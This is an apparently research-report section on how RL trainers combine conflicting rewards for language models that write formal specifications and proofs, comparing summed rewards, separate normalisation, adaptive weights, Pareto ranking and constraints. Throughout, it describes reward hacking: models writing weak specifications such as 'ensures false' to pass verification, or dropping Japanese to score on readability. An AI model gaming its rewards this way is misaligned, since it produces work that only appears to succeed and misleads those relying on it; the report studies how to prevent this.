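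### From theorems to specifications

The evidence on clutter and on training a proposer comes from mathematics, where a theorem does not have to describe a program. A loose theorem can still be a useful exercise, because nobody has to rely on it. The same is true of a proposed specification used only to train the solver. But if the proposer will later write specifications for people to use, any habit of writing weak ones that it learns in training will carry over.

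The solver can also avoid difficulty more easily with programs than in mathematics, because it can choose a trivial program that satisfies a weak specification, whereas in mathematics it has to prove the statement as given. A rule that excludes problems with high pass rates will reject these easy cases, but not a specification that is hard for reasons unrelated to the program's output, like the fact about $k^3 - k$.

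None of the three systems varies the weight between solvability and strength. Bailey and colleagues switch the Guide on or off, Dong and Ma fix their selection rules, and Wilf and colleagues vary only the requested difficulty. Adding a strength term is also harder here than in the Dafny experiments, because a newly proposed problem has no reference specification and negative tests need a trusted program to supply the right outputs. Zeng and colleagues' test for a single allowed output requires a verified program, so it could score only the problems the solver had solved.

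The Guide would be a poor substitute for a strength term. It rates a single simple statement best for complexity and rates two or three joined statements worse. Applied unchanged to specifications, it would rate the complete three-clause specification of Max worse for complexity than a version with only one of the clauses, and so would reward the proposer for dropping clauses.

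## Experiments on competing rewards in other language-model training

The experiments on specifications and proofs compared only a few fixed rewards. Researchers who train language models for other tasks have tried more ways of combining conflicting rewards, such as those for accuracy and length or correctness and format. Some normalise each reward separately. Others change the weights during training, compare answers by Pareto dominance, or maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

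None of the experiments on specifications and proofs described so far uses any of these methods, and there appears to be no published test of them on that task. The most similar step is AuXSpec's division by the standard deviation of a whole batch. GDPO also includes this step, but AuXSpec applies it to a single staged reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

Standard GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total, which favours the reward that varies most. Separate normalisation swaps the two steps. For a verification result $v_i$ and a strength $s_i$, it first computes

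$$A_i^v = \frac{v_i - \mathrm{mean}(v)}{\mathrm{std}(v)}, \qquad A_i^s = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

and then adds them as $w_v A_i^v + w_s A_i^s$. Ichihara and colleagues stop there, with equal weights. In GDPO, Liu and colleagues also standardise the result across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the sum of the two rewards raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Normalising each reward separately raised both scores slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred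 the translations from separate normalisation to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and those from the summed reward to the original model's 35.6% of the time. English text that scores well for readable Japanese is similar to `ensures false`, which scores well when the reward measures only specification strength.

In their main test on mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a hard reward for a correct answer and an easy one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped, whether the rewards were summed or separately normalised. Correctness recovered better with separate normalisation (GDPO).

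They then tried two ways of putting correctness first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult school competition, by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The other way was to pay the length reward only for correct answers. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
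|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | Summed | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | Summed | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning eliminated the crowding out but led to more overlong answers. It also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the weight on length now steadily raised the share of overlong answers. The gain in accuracy is less general than it appears in the table. With GDPO, conditioning changed accuracy on the other four benchmarks by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

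This only partly supports the kind of gate that SpecRL uses. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so a model cannot make correctness easier to achieve. But a model that writes its own specification can make verification easier by writing a weaker one, and a gate does not prevent this.

The evidence for GDPO is mixed. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for accuracy and length. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training with a summed reward and 38.8% with separate normalisation alone. With GDPO it fell to 13.4%, although 97.8% of answers met the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way.

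The batch step distinguishes GDPO from separate normalisation alone, so it is the most obvious possible cause of GDPO's poor performance, although Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it. The step could do harm when most groups tie on most rewards, because the batch's spread is then small and dividing by it enlarges the remaining differences. Specifications that are rarely proved would create many such ties. The two papers used different models and settings, and each reported results that favoured its own method, so a trainer could not safely assume that GDPO would beat a plain sum.

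### Changing the weights during training

Jiang and colleagues' own method recomputes the weights in every group, in proportion to how widely each reward varies:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group. Multiplying each separately normalised advantage by its new weight and adding them gives

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l},$$

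where $r$ is the ordinary weighted sum. The standard deviations in the numerator have cancelled, so the method always ranks a group's answers exactly as a plain sum does. Only the size of the update changes, and it shrinks most where the rewards conflict. Even so, accuracy was 42.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 3.2 points above the summed reward, and nearly every answer met the length limit. Smaller steps in conflicted groups may be worth having, but they would not stop a sum from ranking an unproved specification first.

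Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, change the weights over the course of a run. They compute a gradient $\nabla J_k$ for each reward, which is the direction of change in the model that raises that reward fastest. Each weight is then updated by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, I_k}{\mu}\right), \qquad I_k = \nabla J_k \cdot \sum_l \nabla J_l,$$

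and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed. A reward gains weight relative to the others if it has a large gradient and if improving it also improves the others.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and compared the results with those from three fixed sets of weights. Each figure below is an average over the Pareto frontier of checkpoints from GRPO training.

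| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adaptive | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adaptive run matches the best accuracy with much shorter answers. But Lu and colleagues also report a second set of fixed-weight runs, which used a constant learning rate. In that set, the weights favouring brevity and clarity reached 83.7% accuracy with 650-token answers and a clarity score of 0.970, so ordinary training settings mattered about as much as adaptive weights. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate and the adaptive method brought little gain. Those models are the closer parallel to verified code, where proof success and specification strength conflict.

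Their other method multiplies every reward by a factor that grows when a checkpoint extends the Pareto frontier. In standard GRPO, a factor shared by a whole group cancels out, so this method should have almost no effect. The GRPO results are consistent with this, as accuracy rose for two sets of weights and fell for the third.

A simpler reason to change the weights during training is that some rewards stop improving before others. In *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge answers, the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps while the others kept improving. A reward for compiling would probably level off early in Dafny too. But raising a weight too far is risky. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, caps the weight on variety because too much pressure for variety can make the model invent unrelated objects. Too much weight on specification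 strength could likewise produce clauses that are false of the program.

### Comparing answers without a total

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that compares answers check by check instead of summing rewards. One answer dominates another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. For each group of answers, POLPO trains the model to raise the total probability of all complete rankings consistent with these comparisons. If each of two answers passes a check that the other fails, POLPO doesn't require either to rank higher.

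The controlled test of POLPO uses a small program generator rather than a language model. The generator fills in a program that must print "Fizz", "Buzz" or "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by one or both of two divisors, and the program is checked on 60 inputs. With POLPO, the generator reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program in all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors, after about 100,000 sampled programs. With a reward for the share of inputs passed, it reached 90% in three, three and one of the five runs for the three pairs, even with 512,000 programs. With a reward only for complete success, it did not reach 90% in any run.

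With the divisors 3 and 11, the share-based reward produced programs that passed 98.07% of inputs on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing input 33, which is divisible by both. Under POLPO, that chance was 99.28%. A specification can likewise score well on a count of negative tests while missing a clause, as in the list-search example from SpecRL. Pareto dominance would not rank the specification without the reference's guarantee above the one with it, because each rejects wrong outputs that the other allows.

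Yamashita and colleagues also report more complete successes with language models on coding and instruction-following tasks. Their tests don't include a check that the model can make easier, as it could by writing a weaker specification.

### Holding one reward above a floor

A constraint replaces the weight with a target. To maximise strength while keeping the verification rate at or above a floor $f$, a trainer works with

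$$J_s + \lambda\,(J_v - f),$$

where $J_s$ is average strength, $J_v$ is the verification rate and the multiplier $\lambda$ is never negative. The model is updated to increase this expression. The multiplier rises while verification is below the floor and falls when it is above. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this pattern in a run that limits harmful answers: the multiplier climbed until the model met the limit, then declined.

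Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt the method to GRPO. They normalise each term separately and scale the weights to add up to 1. With one constraint the advantage is

$$A_i = (1-\lambda)\,A_i^s + \lambda\,A_i^v.$$

In their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was rewarded for short answers while constraints protected correctness, format and the use of whole-number answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 billion parameters:

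| Method | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constraints, rewards summed before normalising | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constraints, each reward normalised separately | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constraints with PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate rewards | 89.1% | 328 |

Under GDPO, brevity crowded out correctness, and the constraint largely prevented this. The two middle rows are the best evidence for separate normalisation in this setting. When the terms share one standard deviation, raising one multiplier changes the effective weight of every other term, so the constraint may not tighten as intended. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead drops the standard deviation, because dividing by it alters the gradient of the constrained objective.

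A second experiment, on simulated driving, seems to count against gates. Multiplying the reward by zero after any serious violation gave a driving score of 0.612, below the 0.651 of the model before reinforcement learning. Using constraints instead gave 0.774. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because their gate still rewarded correctness on its own, whereas the driving reward was zero after a violation. The driving reward resembles the pure product in the earlier calculation, which gives little guidance to a model that rarely succeeds. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing impaired speech, describes a related weakness of products, which is that the incentive to improve one factor is weak when the other is low. Its remedy is a logarithm, which would not work with a yes-or-no verdict because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

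For specifications, a floor on verification shares a flaw with the weighted sum: a model could meet it by mixing empty specifications with complete but unprovable ones. Suppose instead that the trainer maximises the verification rate and requires verified specifications to have an average strength of at least $t$. The reward for each answer then becomes (author's calculation)

$$v_i\,\bigl[(1 - \lambda t) + \lambda s_i\bigr].$$

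This reward has the same form as the gated reward, with $a = 1 - \lambda t$ and $b = \lambda$, but the ratio $b/a$ adapts. On the straight frontier $p = 1 - s$, a floor of 0.4 gives a ratio of 5, three times the ratio in SpecRL's reward. As the model improved at proofs, the multiplier $\lambda$ could fall without manual retuning. However, in groups where every answer verifies, GRPO's standardisation would still cancel the multiplier's effect.

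### One invented group under each method

Consider an example made up for this report, with eight answers to one problem. One answer proves a weak specification, with strength 0.25. Another has the same specification, but its proof fails. Three have complete specifications but failed proofs, and three do not compile and score 0 for strength. Strength is rewarded even without a proof, and the weights are 0.3 for verification and 0.5 for strength unless the table gives others.

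| Method | Weak, verified (1) | Complete, failed (3) | Weak, failed (1) | Does not compile (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.74 | +1.06 | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.58 | +0.52 | −0.32 | −0.60 |
| Weights by spread (Jiang and colleagues) | +0.52 | +0.76 | −0.41 | −0.79 |
| Weights by gradient (Lu and colleagues), moved to 0.2 and 0.6 | +0.24 | +1.18 | −0.52 | −1.08 |
| Pareto comparisons | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.12 | −0.88 |
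| Floor on verification, λ = 0.2 | +0.19 | +0.93 | −0.41 | −0.86 |
| Floor on verification, λ = 0.8 | +2.03 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.50 |

(The second row omits GDPO's batch step. The Pareto row gives the push on each answer at the start of training and assumes that the two weak specifications reject the same tests. Signs and order are comparable between rows, but sizes are not.)

The plain sum of the rewards most strongly favours complete but unproved specifications. Normalising the rewards separately narrowly reverses this, because a single verification success counts for more when the verification term has its own scale.

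Gradient-based weights could make the problem worse. If the eight answers affect the model equally and independently, the influence $I_k$ for strength is about twice that for verification, so the method shifts weight towards strength. A reward that is rarely earned has a small gradient, so the method can give it too little weight.

Pareto comparisons rank the weak proof and the unproved complete specifications equally. With the floor, the order depends on the multiplier λ. The proof ranks above the complete specifications once λ passes about 0.36, and the complete specifications lose their positive advantage above about 0.77. If the model is far below the floor, training will reach it, but by reinforcing a weak specification. Rewarding strength only after a proof would rank the verified answer first in every row, but it would also reinforce the weak specification.

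### Rare proofs and missing scores

In most of the experiments above, the model earned the hard reward fairly often. Proofs can be much rarer, as in SpecRL's runs on programs with several methods. When no answer in a group verifies, strength is the only signal left, whether the rewards are normalised separately or simply summed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* found that in its failing groups, dividing by the standard deviation determined whether a side reward was harmless or catastrophic.

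Two remedies for yes-or-no rewards would affect specifications differently. *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the batch's standard deviation, as AuXSpec does, which would reduce the push towards a lone weak proof. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of the groups of four in one run gave no gradient. It replaces the comparison within each group with a fixed +1 for success and −1 for failure, so even groups in which every attempt fails produce a gradient. But if eight attempts at a strong specification all failed, this would make the strong clauses less likely along with the faulty proofs.

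Strength also has no natural value for an answer that does not compile, and the table scores it as 0. If a trainer instead leaves such answers out when normalising strength, the separately normalised advantages become +0.18 for the weak proof, +0.29 for the complete failures, −0.73 for the weak failure and −0.11 for the broken programs. The complete failures again score higher than the weak proof, and the broken programs now score higher than the weak failure, which compiles. A separate reward for compiling could correct this, but it would add a third weight to choose.

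### Choosing a point on the frontier

With any method, someone must still decide how to trade off proof success against specification strength. Lu and colleagues' frontiers consist of many checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. With constraints, the decision is where to set the threshold. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, loosening the limit on harm made answers more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose an intermediate limit.

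A floor is at least easier to discuss than a weight, because a programmer can question a requirement that verified specifications reject 80% of the negative tests on average, but not a five-to-three weighting. However, an average treats all programs alike, even though some callers depend on a guarantee that others can do without.
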